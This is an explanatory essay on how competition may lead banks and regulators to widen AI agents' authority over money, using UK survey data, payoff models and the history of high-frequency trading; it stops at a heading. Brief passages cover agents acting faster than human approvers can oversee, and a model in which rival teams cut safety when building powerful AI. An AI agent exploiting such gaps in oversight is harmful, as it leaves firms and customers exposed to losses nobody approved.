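# How competition leads financial firms and governments to give AI agents more authority over money

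## What financial authority is, and how much of it AI agents hold

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as accounts, databases or trading systems. Banks, insurers, funds and payment companies now use agents widely, and some public authorities are building their own. Most agents prepare work for people to check. Some act on their own within set rules, and a very few act with little supervision.

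One argument is that competition will leave AI agents with more control over money than anyone would have chosen for the financial system as a whole. On this view, a firm that lets its agents do more gains an edge, so its competitors do the same and governments allow it. To assess this argument, we first need to know what it means for software to hold authority over money and how much it holds now.

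### Agents, algorithms and chatbots

Financial authority is permission to commit money, credit or assets on behalf of a person or an institution, subject to any limits attached. A finance director has a lot of it, a junior clerk has a little, and an outside adviser has none, however often the client follows the advice. A principal (a firm, a customer or a public body) delegates this authority by giving it to an agent. Economists used these terms about people long before anyone applied them to software, and they worried that the agent might not pursue what the principal wants. Jonathan Hall, the outgoing external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, discussed this problem in a speech in November 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), he acknowledged that AI agents may bring a "new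 age of delegation", but said that neither delegation nor the risk of misalignment between principal and agent is new.

Software has also held financial authority for decades. A fixed trading algorithm might sell 1,000 of a pension fund's shares each minute and stop if the price falls below a set level. It commits real money faster than a person could follow, but its programmers decided in advance what it does in each case. A chatbot that only advises can handle questions nobody foresaw, but it cannot sell shares.

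An AI agent both works out its own steps and has access to the account. Zhao and Zheng (2026), who surveyed research on agents in financial markets, attribute the difference between agents and both older kinds of software to "goal-oriented autonomy, continuous learning, and multi-agent coordination". Of these, only continuous learning is unnecessary for an agent, since a model that never changes after its release can still plan a series of payments.

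People can find out what a trading algorithm may do by reading its rules. The principal of an AI agent instead writes down a goal and some limits, and the model generates the steps in between. The limits therefore have to provide much of the control that used to come from the code.

Regulators draw a similar line. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat customers and markets, published guidance on agents in November 2026. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told members of Parliament in October that a tool that gives only general information falls outside UK financial regulation.

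### One treasury agent at four levels of autonomy

Financial authority comes in degrees. A hypothetical manufacturer has £20 million spread over five bank accounts. Its treasury, the department that manages cash, pays suppliers, moves money between accounts so that none runs out, invests spare cash overnight and borrows when there is too little. The company installs an AI agent, and on Monday an invoice for £40,000 arrives. What happens next depends on the agent's level of autonomy, meaning how far it may act without a human decision.

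At the level of decision support, the agent checks the invoice against the purchase order, forecasts the week's balance and suggests paying on Thursday, the last day of an early-payment discount. The treasurer then decides whether to pay. This arrangement is called a human in the loop, because a person must approve each action before it takes effect. The agent holds no financial authority, but it may still have considerable influence, particularly if the treasurer gets two hundred suggestions a day and approves them without reading them.

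In bounded action, the company sets a permission limit, a rule that caps what the agent may do. The agent can now pay invoices of up to £10,000 to suppliers on an approved list without anyone reviewing them, but the treasurer must still approve the £40,000 invoice.

Under conditional autonomy, the agent acts alone unless a condition sends the case to a person. It pays the £40,000, but would stop for, say, an amount above £250,000 or an invoice that matches no order.

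Moving from bounded action to conditional autonomy reverses the default for cases nobody foresaw, so they go through instead of going to a person. Suppose a fraudster gets into a supplier's email account and writes that the supplier has changed banks. Under bounded action, the payment stops because the new account is not on the approved list, even if nobody at the company ever thought about this kind of fraud. Under conditional autonomy, it stops only if somebody thought of it and wrote a condition to catch it.

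Under broad autonomy, the treasurer gives the agent a goal, such as keeping enough cash for two weeks of bills at the lowest cost. The agent then decides on its own when to pay bills, moves money between accounts, buys and sells short-term investments, and draws on the company's credit line. The treasurer reads a report in the evening and can switch the agent off, but by then the day's decisions have taken effect.

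The division into four levels is a convention. The Bank of England and the FCA use matching categories in their survey of firms, but the Mills Review, a July 2026 FCA study of AI in retail finance, uses a spectrum of five, according to the law firm Skadden's podcast *The Mills Review*. Surveys with different scales will classify the same agent differently.

### What a level of autonomy leaves out

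The level determines when a person has to decide. How much damage the agent can do before then depends on the amount of money, the speed and type of action, the chance of undoing it, and the agent's power to instruct other agents.

A limit of £10,000 per payment sounds modest. But if the agent can make one payment a second and no rule caps the total, it can commit £36 million in an hour. The manufacturer's £20 million would be gone in a little over half an hour. The most that the company can lose before anyone steps in is roughly:

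loss = cap per action × actions per minute × minutes until a person intervenes

up to whatever the accounts hold. With fifteen minutes until someone notices, that comes to £9 million. A company that cuts the cap to a tenth and lets the agent run ten times as fast has gained nothing. Speed is also what the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, picked out when she spoke to Reuters in December 2025. Agentic AI brings new risks, she said in the interview that The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) carried, primarily because of "the ability for something to be done at pace".

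The ceiling in that sum applies only to some types of action. An agent allowed only to pay bills can at worst empty the company's accounts. An agent allowed to draw on a credit line can commit money the company does not have, and one allowed to trade with borrowed money can lose more than it put in.

Whether a transaction can be reversed matters as much as its size. A company's treasurer can undo a transfer between two of the company's accounts the next morning. But money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered, and a trade can be reversed only at the market price at that time. So a sensible company might let its agent move £5 million between the company's accounts but not send £5,000 to a stranger.

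Last, an agent may have the power to instruct other agents. If a treasury agent can call on four payment agents, each with a £10,000 limit, the treasury agent's own limit no longer caps what the group can pay. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA plans to work with industry and AI developers on a framework for agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

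Two firms can therefore both report "bounded action" even if one firm's agent renews £50 software subscriptions and the other's can pay out £36 million an hour.

### What UK firms report

The most detailed public figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI. 105 of them completed the full survey, which asked detailed questions about agents. Among those 105 firms, 80% have deployed AI agents and another 14% plan to within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

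Deployment means quite different things at each level. DIGIT reports the shares in the table, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Level of autonomy | What the agent may do | Share of the 105 firms | Number of firms, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Recommend, while people decide | 80% | 84 |
| Bounded action | Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
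| Broad autonomy | Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to 150% because one firm can run several agents at several levels. The four categories overlap, and firms in the 46% may still use agents for decision support.

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms, and it matters a great deal which two. The ten respondents with the most AI account for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms rate as highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Two small lenders that each had a broadly autonomous coding assistant would matter much less than two of the largest banks, but the share of firms would be 2% in either case.

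The level also does not show whether an agent handles money, and most agents do not. The most common agents are for office productivity and writing code, and an agent that rewrites code within predefined rules counts towards the 46% without having any financial authority. Agents send automated messages to customers at 16% of firms, or 34% including planned deployments. According to DIGIT, no more than 9% of firms use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or plan to do so in the coming year.

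This 9% is the survey's most useful number for judging who controls money. It represents at most about nine firms, some of which may only have plans. The figure seems to apply to each activity separately, in which case the share of firms that have or plan at least one of the three could be somewhat higher.

The survey was voluntary and stayed open until 31 July 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's client notice *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), so the answers describe firms in the middle of that year. Firms with an AI programme have more reason to answer and to finish a long questionnaire, so the 80% may well be too high for the sector. The 2% could be too low, since a firm that reports to its own supervisor has some reason to describe its agents as closely watched.

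### Why the comparison with 2024 needs care

The same regulators ran a survey two years earlier. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 75% of 118 firms used AI and that 2% of uses had fully autonomous decision-making. Now 86% of firms use AI, and 2% have broadly autonomous agents. Adoption appears to have risen, but the two 2% figures don't show whether autonomy stayed the same, because the first is a share of uses and the second is a share of firms.

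The 2% figures for 2024 and 2026 can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of use cases and the second is a share of firms. A firm with fifty AI systems, one of them fully autonomous, would have added one autonomous use case out of fifty to the 2024 count, but in 2026 the whole firm would be counted in the 2%. The systems differ too. The most common model type in 2024, at 32% of use cases, was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, for instance to score a loan application. Transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots and agents, made up 10%. A scoring model that makes automatic decisions is very different from an agent that plans its own steps. The 2024 executive summary gives no figure for agents.

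The evidence on adoption is only slightly stronger. Legal 500 warns that both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys. The mix of respondents alone can change the total. In 2024, 95% of insurers used AI, compared with only 57% of financial market infrastructure firms, the group that includes exchanges and payment companies. A sample with more insurers and fewer exchanges would show higher adoption even if no firm had changed anything. Adoption probably did rise, since the share also rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, but the eleven-point increase since then should not be read as a growth rate.

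### Why other surveys give other pictures

In April 2026 the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), a research centre at Cambridge's business school, published a worldwide survey, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*. Over half of the surveyed firms were experimenting with agents, but only around 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage, according to Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*.

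The 21% from Cambridge and the 80% from the UK could both be right. Cambridge surveyed firms worldwide, and those with mature AI are most likely to be in advanced economies and to have spent heavily on it. Cambridge also classified firms by how far they had got with agents, while the UK regulators classified agents by how freely they act. A bank with one coding agent on trial in one team might tick "deployed" on the UK form and "pilot" on the Cambridge one. The stage a firm has reached also doesn't show how much authority its agents have, since a fully deployed agent may have none and a pilot may involve real payments.

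A bigger clash turns out to be mostly a matter of words. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms have deployed agents and that 93% of those give them autonomy, figures that CIO Dive repeats. Ninety-three per cent against two! The software vendor Cognetryx gives a breakdown that appears to come from the same survey:

- 7% of firms keep a human in every decision.
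- 55% run "limited autonomy" with active human oversight, which Cognetryx itself describes as the human-in-the-loop model.
- 33% let the agent act on its own inside set guardrails.
- 5% grant high autonomy for critical actions.

The 93% is everyone outside the first group, and more than half of these firms would probably fall under decision support or bounded action in the UK survey. If the 5% is a share of firms with agents, it equals about 3% of all firms surveyed, close to the 2% in the UK survey. This share is the only thing that both surveys measure in a similar way.

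Figures from suppliers and forecasters deserve less weight. Finastra, which sells software to banks, finds that 99% of UK financial firms use AI, Computer Weekly reports, compared with 86% in the regulators' survey. Gartner, a research firm, predicted in late 2025 that 40% of financial firms would be using AI agents by the end of 2026. The UK regulators found twice that share by July, but they used their own sample and definition, and such percentages mean little unless readers know what the firms were asked.

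### What particular agents may do

Individual cases avoid some of these problems, since one can ask what each agent is permitted to do. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, has a system called LAW ("Legal Agentic Workflows"), in which several specialised agents work through contracts for the bank's custody and fund services business. According to Deloitte, they answer the legal team's queries with 92.9% accuracy. This is decision support, because the agents read and report but do not commit money.

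The accuracy figure partly explains why. About one answer in fourteen is wrong. A lawyer who reads the answer can tolerate that, since checking it against the contract takes a few minutes. If an agent made 200 payments a day with the same error rate, around fourteen of them would be wrong, and some of the money would not be recovered. Paying invoices is easier than reading custody contracts, so the real error rate would presumably be lower, but it would have to be much lower to be acceptable.

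JPMorgan, the investment bank Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater use AI in their business but do not let it decide trades by itself. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported this in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), drawing on a Financial Times report of 13 November.

Agentic payments are still at the trial stage. Rusu told the Treasury Select Committee in October 2026 that applications to the FCA's AI Lab and its "supercharged sandbox", where firms can test products with the regulator's support, had risen by roughly 50% in a year. Legal 500 notes that the applications include several pilots of agentic payments. The FCA is also developing its own agent, a "market first responder" that will have no money to spend but will help supervise around 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets.

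Agents can do more than firms let them do. The FCA noted in October that agents can already manage payments and investments and deal with other agents. In most firms, permission limits block some payments that the technology would allow.

### The argument in five premises

A sceptic would say that gap shows competition does not force firms to hand over authority. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan compete hard, and each could let an AI agent trade now, but neither does. If competition had this effect, it should appear there first. The gap may instead exist because 2026 is early. The technology is young, and one would expect firms to relax the limits they set for a new tool. The share of firms with agents that write to customers may double within a year if plans hold. One survey cannot show which explanation is right. That would require asking the same firms the same questions for several years about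 what they allow their agents to do with money.

The argument that competition will close the gap has five premises, and any one of them can fail without the others. For instance, agents' permissions might grow just because the agents work well and managers stop worrying, without any pressure from rivals. Agents could then end up with as much authority as competition would have given them, but a treaty or a rule against racing would do little to prevent it.

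1. Delegation brings a private advantage. The firm that gives an agent more authority saves costs or acts faster, and it keeps the gain. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells such systems to banks, puts the advantage in speed: a small business that asks for a loan could have its answer in five minutes where it used to wait 14 days, he told PYMNTS, in *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). Boston Consulting Group estimates that AI could bring retail banks more than $370 billion in yearly profit by 2030 and beyond. Both are forecasts from people who sell the remedy, and the second is about AI in general.

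2. Rivals must answer it. Once one firm delegates, the others lose business unless they do the same, and some of them delegate more than they think wise. This is a competitive race, in which each actor moves faster or accepts more risk because it expects its rivals to do so. The consultants at McKinsey certainly talk to banks in these terms: "This time, there is no grace period," they write in a passage that The Business Times quotes in *Banks enter a critical era of AI adoption*. That is evidence of the pressure banks hear about. It is not yet evidence that they give way to it, and the ban on AI trading decisions at four large firms is evidence that some of them don't.

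3. Permissions grow by steps. No board votes to give an agent broad autonomy over the firm's cash. Someone raises a limit from £10,000 to £25,000, someone else drops an approval that never once led to a refusal, and each step looks reasonable next to the one before. The survey figures are a snapshot, so they can neither confirm nor refute this.

4. Governments face a like pressure. A country that restricts agents may lose financial business to one that does not, and this can push governments to adjust their rules to attract or keep firms, a process that economists call regulatory competition. There is a second pressure, which people often run together with it. Sheldon Mills, who led the FCA's review, said that regulators would have to adopt AI themselves to keep up with the industry, and he told the Financial Times: "It is an arms race." His race is between supervisors and the firms they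 supervise, and it would go on even if every government had the same rules.

5. The sum is more fragile and harder to oversee than anyone chose. Each firm weighs its own gains and losses when it extends an agent's authority, but part of the harm may fall on others: an externality. If many agents fail or sell at the same moment, the trouble can spread and interrupt services on which the whole economy depends, which is what regulators mean by systemic risk. Oversight weakens too, because people cannot approve every step at the speed of software. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has already conceded the point. To rely on a human in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic", she said in a speech in Sintra that FStech reported in *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. With so few agents in charge of money today, the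 fragility in this premise is a matter of models, of forecasts and of what happened with earlier kinds of automation.

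## Why a firm delegates when every firm might prefer to wait

A bank that gives its AI agents more authority may win business from banks that do not, and those banks then have to decide whether to do the same. Economists treat such choices as games, in which each player's payoff depends on what the others do. A simple game with invented numbers shows how two sensible banks could both delegate and both regret it, and how little has to change for the problem to disappear.

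### Two banks, four outcomes

North and South are two banks that lend to the same small businesses. Each can let an AI agent approve loans on its own (delegate) or keep a loan officer in charge of every approval (hold back). The table shows their yearly profits in millions of pounds.

| | South holds back | South delegates |
|---|---|---|
| North holds back | North 10, South 10 | North 6, South 13 |
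| North delegates | North 13, South 6 | North 8, South 8 |

If South holds back, North earns 10 by holding back too and 13 by delegating, because borrowers like a quick answer and switch from South to North to get one. If South delegates, North earns 6 by holding back and 8 by delegating. So North earns more by delegating whatever South does, and the same is true for South. Both therefore delegate and earn 8 each, although each would earn 10 if both held back.

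Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Delegating is a dominant strategy, meaning the best reply to anything the other side might do. The outcome doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake, and North's managers would still delegate however carefully they studied the table. Talking to South wouldn't help either, because if North believed South's promise to hold back, North could earn 13 by delegating.

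When both banks delegate, they earn less than if neither had. Both now give quick answers, so neither attracts borrowers from the other, but both have paid for the systems and bear the cost of the agents' errors. They may also have cut their prices, in which case part of the lost profit has gone to borrowers and the public has little reason to object. A dilemma for the banks therefore doesn't prove that anyone else is harmed. A price war has the same payoff table, and competition authorities try to stop firms from agreeing to end one.

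### What happens when the numbers change

If joint delegation pays each bank 12, the dilemma is gone. Both banks still delegate, but they are better off than before, and a rule that stopped them from delegating would cost each of them 2. This is ordinary innovation, though in the first year an outsider could hardly tell it from the dilemma, because in both cases one bank delegates and the other quickly follows.

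Suppose instead that joint delegation still pays 8, but a bank that delegates alone loses 4, perhaps because customers distrust it or the supervisor singles it out. It now earns 9 instead of 13. If South holds back, North should hold back too (10 against 9). If South delegates, North should as well (8 against 6). Either outcome can last, and North's choice depends on what it expects. Let p be the probability that South delegates:

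- North expects 9 − p if it delegates.
- North expects 10 − 4p if it holds back.

Delegating is better once p exceeds one third. In this version talk does help, because North will wait if South credibly announces that it will wait. But consultants who tell every bank that its competitors are about to delegate can cause the rush they predict, even if every bank would have preferred to wait.

The banks' choice can also change if every delegator has to pay a charge, such as a tax, an insurance premium or the compensation it expects to owe. With a charge of 1, both banks still delegate, and each earns 7. At 2.5, only one bank delegates. It earns 10.5, more than the 10 it would earn if both held back, while the other bank stays at 6 because joining would leave it with 5.5. Above 3, each bank does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so both earn 10 and neither pays the charge.

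### Ten banks and a shared loss

North and South harm each other by taking customers. Delegation can also harm banks that lose no customers, for example if an agent's mistake freezes a payment system that everyone uses. The larger argument about fragility depends on this externality.

Suppose each of ten banks can save 5 by delegating, but each delegation adds 20 to the whole system's expected losses, which the ten banks share equally. A bank that delegates bears 2 of the 20 it adds, so it gains 3, while the other nine bear 18 between them. If all ten delegate, the added losses come to 200, or 20 for each bank, and every bank ends at 5 − 20 = −15. A bank that refused while the other nine delegated would end at −18, so it has no reason to refuse.

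Each delegation saves the bank s and adds a loss of ℓ, which is shared equally among all N banks. A bank gains s − ℓ/N by delegating, so it delegates whenever N is greater than ℓ/s, which here means more than four banks. When all the banks delegate, each ends with s − ℓ. A single bank serving the whole market would bear the full loss of 20, so it would leave the loan officers in place. More competition therefore makes the problem worse, contrary to what people usually expect.

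*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives the same expressions for a different harm. In its model, firms replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and every firm loses sales. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, so firms stop before automating everything. With one set of illustrative numbers and very many firms, they automate twice as much as they would if they could decide together. The paper distinguishes this from a failure to coordinate, because automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, so no voluntary agreement would hold.

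They also show that the effect can reverse. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, automation brings every firm more customers, and firms then automate too little. Similarly, an agent that spots a fraud ring early also protects banks that paid nothing for it, so banks could have too little reason to deploy such agents.

The ten-bank result depends entirely on the figure of 20, which is invented. If each delegation added only 4 to expected losses, every bank would end with a gain of 1. The result also depends on who bears the losses. Suppose each delegation does add 20, but depositors and taxpayers bear four fifths of it. When all ten banks delegate, each bank bears 4 and comes out 1 ahead, while depositors and taxpayers lose 160. The banks would then prefer this outcome to one in which none of them delegates, so an appeal to their common interest would not persuade them to stop.

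### A race with a finish line

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known model of how rivals may cut safety to get ahead in AI development. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

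A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The price is an extra risk ε of causing a disaster. But the team runs that risk only if it wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the price:

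s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(en)

This holds as long as µ is smaller than en. Above that point, all teams take full precautions. With µ and e both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Each extra rival makes a team less likely to win, so the team gives less weight to the danger of its own shortcuts.

If teams learn their own capabilities, or everybody's, the risk given by the formulas rises to 67% for two teams at the same settings and 83% for five. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Extra teams increase the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. Extra teams then reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats many others. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for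 five.

Finance looks less dangerous than the model in some ways. A bank that falls behind this quarter can recover in the next, whereas the model has one race and one winner. The model also has no supervisor. Enmity is probably lower in finance too, since losing customers to a rival is much less bad for a bank than a collapse of the payment system. With five teams and µ at 1, the model's risk of disaster falls from 80% to 60% when enmity (e) drops to 0.5, and to zero when it drops to 0.2. But finance looks more dangerous in one way. Armstrong and colleagues let only the winner cause a disaster, while a payment firm in tenth place can still bring down others.

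I would be wrong to carry the result on information over to banks without checking which game they are playing.

In the version where a bank that delegates alone loses 4, a bank that learns its rival is waiting will wait too, so publishing what each bank allows its agents to do could help both hold back. Publishing this wouldn't help in the dilemma, where a bank delegates even if it knows its rival is waiting.

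### The people who decide

A bank's managers make its choices, and what is good for them can differ from what is good for the bank. Pay is one reason. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), *Cognitive Debt* (2026) in full a preprint on dependence on AI, models a person's payoff as

payoff = output − χ × (shortfall below the average output of others)

where χ measures how hard the competitive pressure is. If everyone keeps up, nobody pays the penalty, yet the fear of it still pushes people to adopt more AI than is good for them as a group.

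The same kind of pay would change the game between North and South. In the version where a lone delegator earns 9, suppose North's chief executive loses one point for every point by which North trails South. If North holds back while South delegates, North earns 6 and South earns 9, so the executive's payoff is 3. Under this pay, delegating is in the executive's interest once the chance that South will delegate exceeds one in six, whereas the threshold for the bank itself was one in three.

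Concern for reputation can have a similar effect even when managers get no bonus. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it can be rational for managers to copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves, even though this is wasteful for society. In their model, able managers receive similar information and poor ones receive noise, so a manager who does what others did looks able. If the investment then fails, employers don't single out any one manager for blame, because the others failed too.

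Chuck Prince gave the most famous description of such pressure in July 2007, when he ran the American bank Citigroup. He told the Financial Times that as long as the music was playing, you had to get up and dance. He was talking about loans for company buyouts, and he expected trouble when the music stopped. Credit markets seized up within weeks, and he resigned that November. The remark is good evidence that a chief executive can see a danger and carry on, but weaker evidence that rivals forced him to, because a banker who just liked the profits might have said the same.

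Herding can also keep banks cautious. If no large bank lets an AI agent trade by itself, the first executive to allow it will take all the blame for any losses. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model investors who choose whether to rely on AI and fund managers who risk dismissal if they depart from the consensus. When this pressure is moderate, either low or high adoption can last. Past a critical level, low adoption can no longer last, and adoption jumps instead of rising smoothly. They caution that such a trap requires strong enough career pressure and is not a universal prediction. If they are right, a few years of low adoption would be weak evidence that banks will stay cautious.

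### Do banks force each other to follow?

Some economists believe that the race has already begun. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, writing in 2025 for the Systemic Risk Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, claimed that banks that deploy AI gain immediate advantages in risk and cash management, trading and customer service. In their view, competitors then have to follow or risk losing market share and even failing. In *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, Danielsson added that this leaves supervisors "no choice but to go along".

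This is true only if the advantage comes quickly and is large enough to make customers switch banks, and if a bank that waits would struggle to catch up. The two economists offer no data on these points. Their claim is also about AI in general rather than agents with authority over money.

In an earlier paper, *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) expected AI to take over higher and higher functions "by stealth" because it costs less and performs better. This is a different reason for AI's spread, and it could apply even to a bank with no rivals.

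### Returns are flat while spending rises

Surveys give little support to the idea that AI brings firms an immediate financial advantage. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's yearly survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), asked 1,719 people in many industries about AI at their organisations. Only 37% attributed any of their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) to AI, compared with 39% a year earlier (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). Just 6% of respondents in the 2026 survey reported both a significant benefit and an effect of at least 5% of earnings.

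Use of agents still grew. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling up agents, compared with 27% the year before. Sixty per cent of all respondents expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year, and respondents in banking were among the most likely to expect this.

Investment could rise while returns stay flat because firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each firm's gain cancels the others', because the technology takes several years to pay off, or because firms are following a fashion. Answers to the survey question don't show which explanation is right. A manager at North could truthfully answer that delegation raised profits if they compare the 8 it earns with the 6 it would earn by holding back, or that it did not if they compare the 8 with the 10 it earned before.

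The share of smaller organisations scaling agents stayed at 22% while large organisations moved ahead. This is harder to explain if competition forces firms to imitate their rivals. Small firms may not compete with large ones, or one year may be too short for them to respond. But if firms that fell behind faced ruin, we would expect the share to have risen at least a little.

The survey's respondents may also expect AI's effects too soon. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. If they overestimate change at rival firms as much as at their own, some firms may start to delegate because they wrongly believe their rivals are rushing to do so.

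### Reasons to hold back

A bank's risk and compliance staff, known as the second line, check what its business units do. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three meetings about AI with banks and insurers. According to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), second-line staff remain cautious about AI, which may delay its deployment. Participants disagreed about whether so much caution was right.

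The caution of risk staff counts against the claim that competition removes all restraint, but it may not last. The Bank of England suggests two possible reasons for it, a shortage of people who understand the technology and a wish to prove to supervisors that the firm meets their expectations. Neither is an objection in principle to agents controlling money. The shortage will ease as banks hire and train experts. Compliance is hard to prove because the usual checks rely on knowing how a model turns inputs into outputs. Several participants wanted to replace those checks with testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes, and once banks have such methods, the same risk staff may approve much more.

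Liability works like the charge in the two-bank game. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger CA$812.02 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares (Damle, 2025, *Are we sleepwalking into an agentic AI crisis?*). That sum is too small to change an airline's plans. But The Star reports that Britain's FCA intends to hold senior managers responsible for what agents do. A manager who could lose a career may weigh the risk differently from a shareholder.

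Firms have no competitive reason to give some tasks to an agent. Damle notes that a fixed script often handles predictable work such as payroll more safely and cheaply. A bank that uses an agent for such work puts no pressure on its competitors to do the same.

A bank can also gain by waiting, because it can learn from its rivals' failures, buy a system that others have tested, and see how supervisors react. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects across all industries by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear value, according to The Star. This forecast can serve as a 40% chance of failure in the game. If South delegates and North waits a year, North earns 6 instead of 8, a loss of 2. Waiting is then worthwhile if a failed project would cost North more than 5, since 0.4 × 5 = 2. This assumes that a year's delay would spare North the failure and that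 the customers it lost would come back. If they never return, North loses money from the delay every year, and Danielsson's warning looks much stronger.

### What would show which game banks are in

The dilemma and the case of innovation differ in how profits change and in how a bank responds to news about its rivals. Adoption figures can't distinguish the two, because banks delegate in both.

| Game | Profits once all delegate | A bank learns that its rivals will wait |
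|---|---|---|
| Dilemma | Lower than before | It delegates anyway |
| Innovation | Higher than before | It delegates anyway |
| A lone delegator loses | Lower than before | It waits too |
| Charge above 3 | Nobody delegates | It waits too |

Researchers would need to know when each real bank widened an agent's authority, for what type of action and with what limit to fill in the table. They would also need profits, prices and market shares for that bank and its closest competitors, before and after the change. The most useful figure would be the loss to a bank that held back while its rivals delegated (the drop from 10 to 6 in the example), because a small loss would mean that rivals are not forcing banks to delegate.

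Ten banks may all raise their agents' limits in the same month because they fear each other or because a better model came out, so timing alone doesn't show why they did it. A rule that stops some banks from delegating but not their rivals would help researchers distinguish the two explanations. Meng and Chen cite research that used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in this way. If one country suspended agents' authority to approve loans, researchers could check whether competing banks abroad also slowed their delegation. Those banks should slow down if they had been delegating out of fear of their suspended rivals, and carry on if they had been delegating because agents do the work better.

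To study the ten-bank problem, supervisors would need more than profit figures. They would have to record what agents' failures cost and who paid, including customers and other banks. They would also need to count near misses, since the largest losses are likely to be rare. Minutes of the meetings at which managers raised an agent's limit would help show whether they did so because of its record, such as six months without errors, or because a competitor had already done the same.

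## What the race for speed in electronic trading shows

In the 1990s, people still handled most trades in shares, bonds and currencies, but computers now handle nearly all of them. This is the best-documented case of competition leading firms to give machines authority over money, because exchanges time-stamp every order and regulators have published detailed findings on the worst failures. Automation saved investors a great deal of money, but a wasteful race for speed followed.

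### A stale quote, step by step

A market maker is a firm that offers to buy and sell the same share all day and earns the gap between its two prices, called the spread. Suppose a share trades on two exchanges. On exchange B, a market maker offers to buy at £9.99 and to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01. A big purchase on exchange A then raises the price there to £10.05. The offer on B is now stale, so anyone can buy the 1,000 shares there at £10.01, sell them on A at £10.05 and make £40.

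1. Ten fast firms, including the market maker, see the new price on A at practically the same moment.
2. The market maker sends B a message to cancel its offer, and the other nine send orders to buy.
3. B's computer handles the messages one at a time, in order of arrival.
4. If a buyer's message arrives first, that buyer makes £40, the market maker loses £40 and the other eight get nothing.

Traders call this latency arbitrage, latency being the delay between an event and the response to it. All ten firms have the same information, but even if they are equally fast, the market maker loses nine times out of ten because only one message can arrive first.

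Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, modelled how market makers recover these losses from investors. In a simplified version, investors make I trades a day with the market maker and pay it half the spread, h, on each. K times a day the price jumps and leaves a stale offer worth g to whoever takes it. With N equally fast firms, the daily profits are:

- market maker: I × h − K × g × (N − 1)/N
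- each of the other firms: K × g/N

Any of the firms could do either job, so the two profits must be equal, which requires I × h = K × g. Investors therefore pay the full value of the stale offers through the spread, regardless of the number of firms, N. With 20 jumps a day worth £40 each, investors pay £800 a day whether there are five or fifty firms.

Extra competitors only divide the prize into smaller shares, and firms keep buying faster equipment until it costs as much as the prize is worth. Budish and colleagues consider this spending socially wasteful because it mostly decides which firm gets the £40. Without the spending, the price on B would still adjust to match the price on A, a few thousandths of a second later.

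### A prize that competition did not shrink

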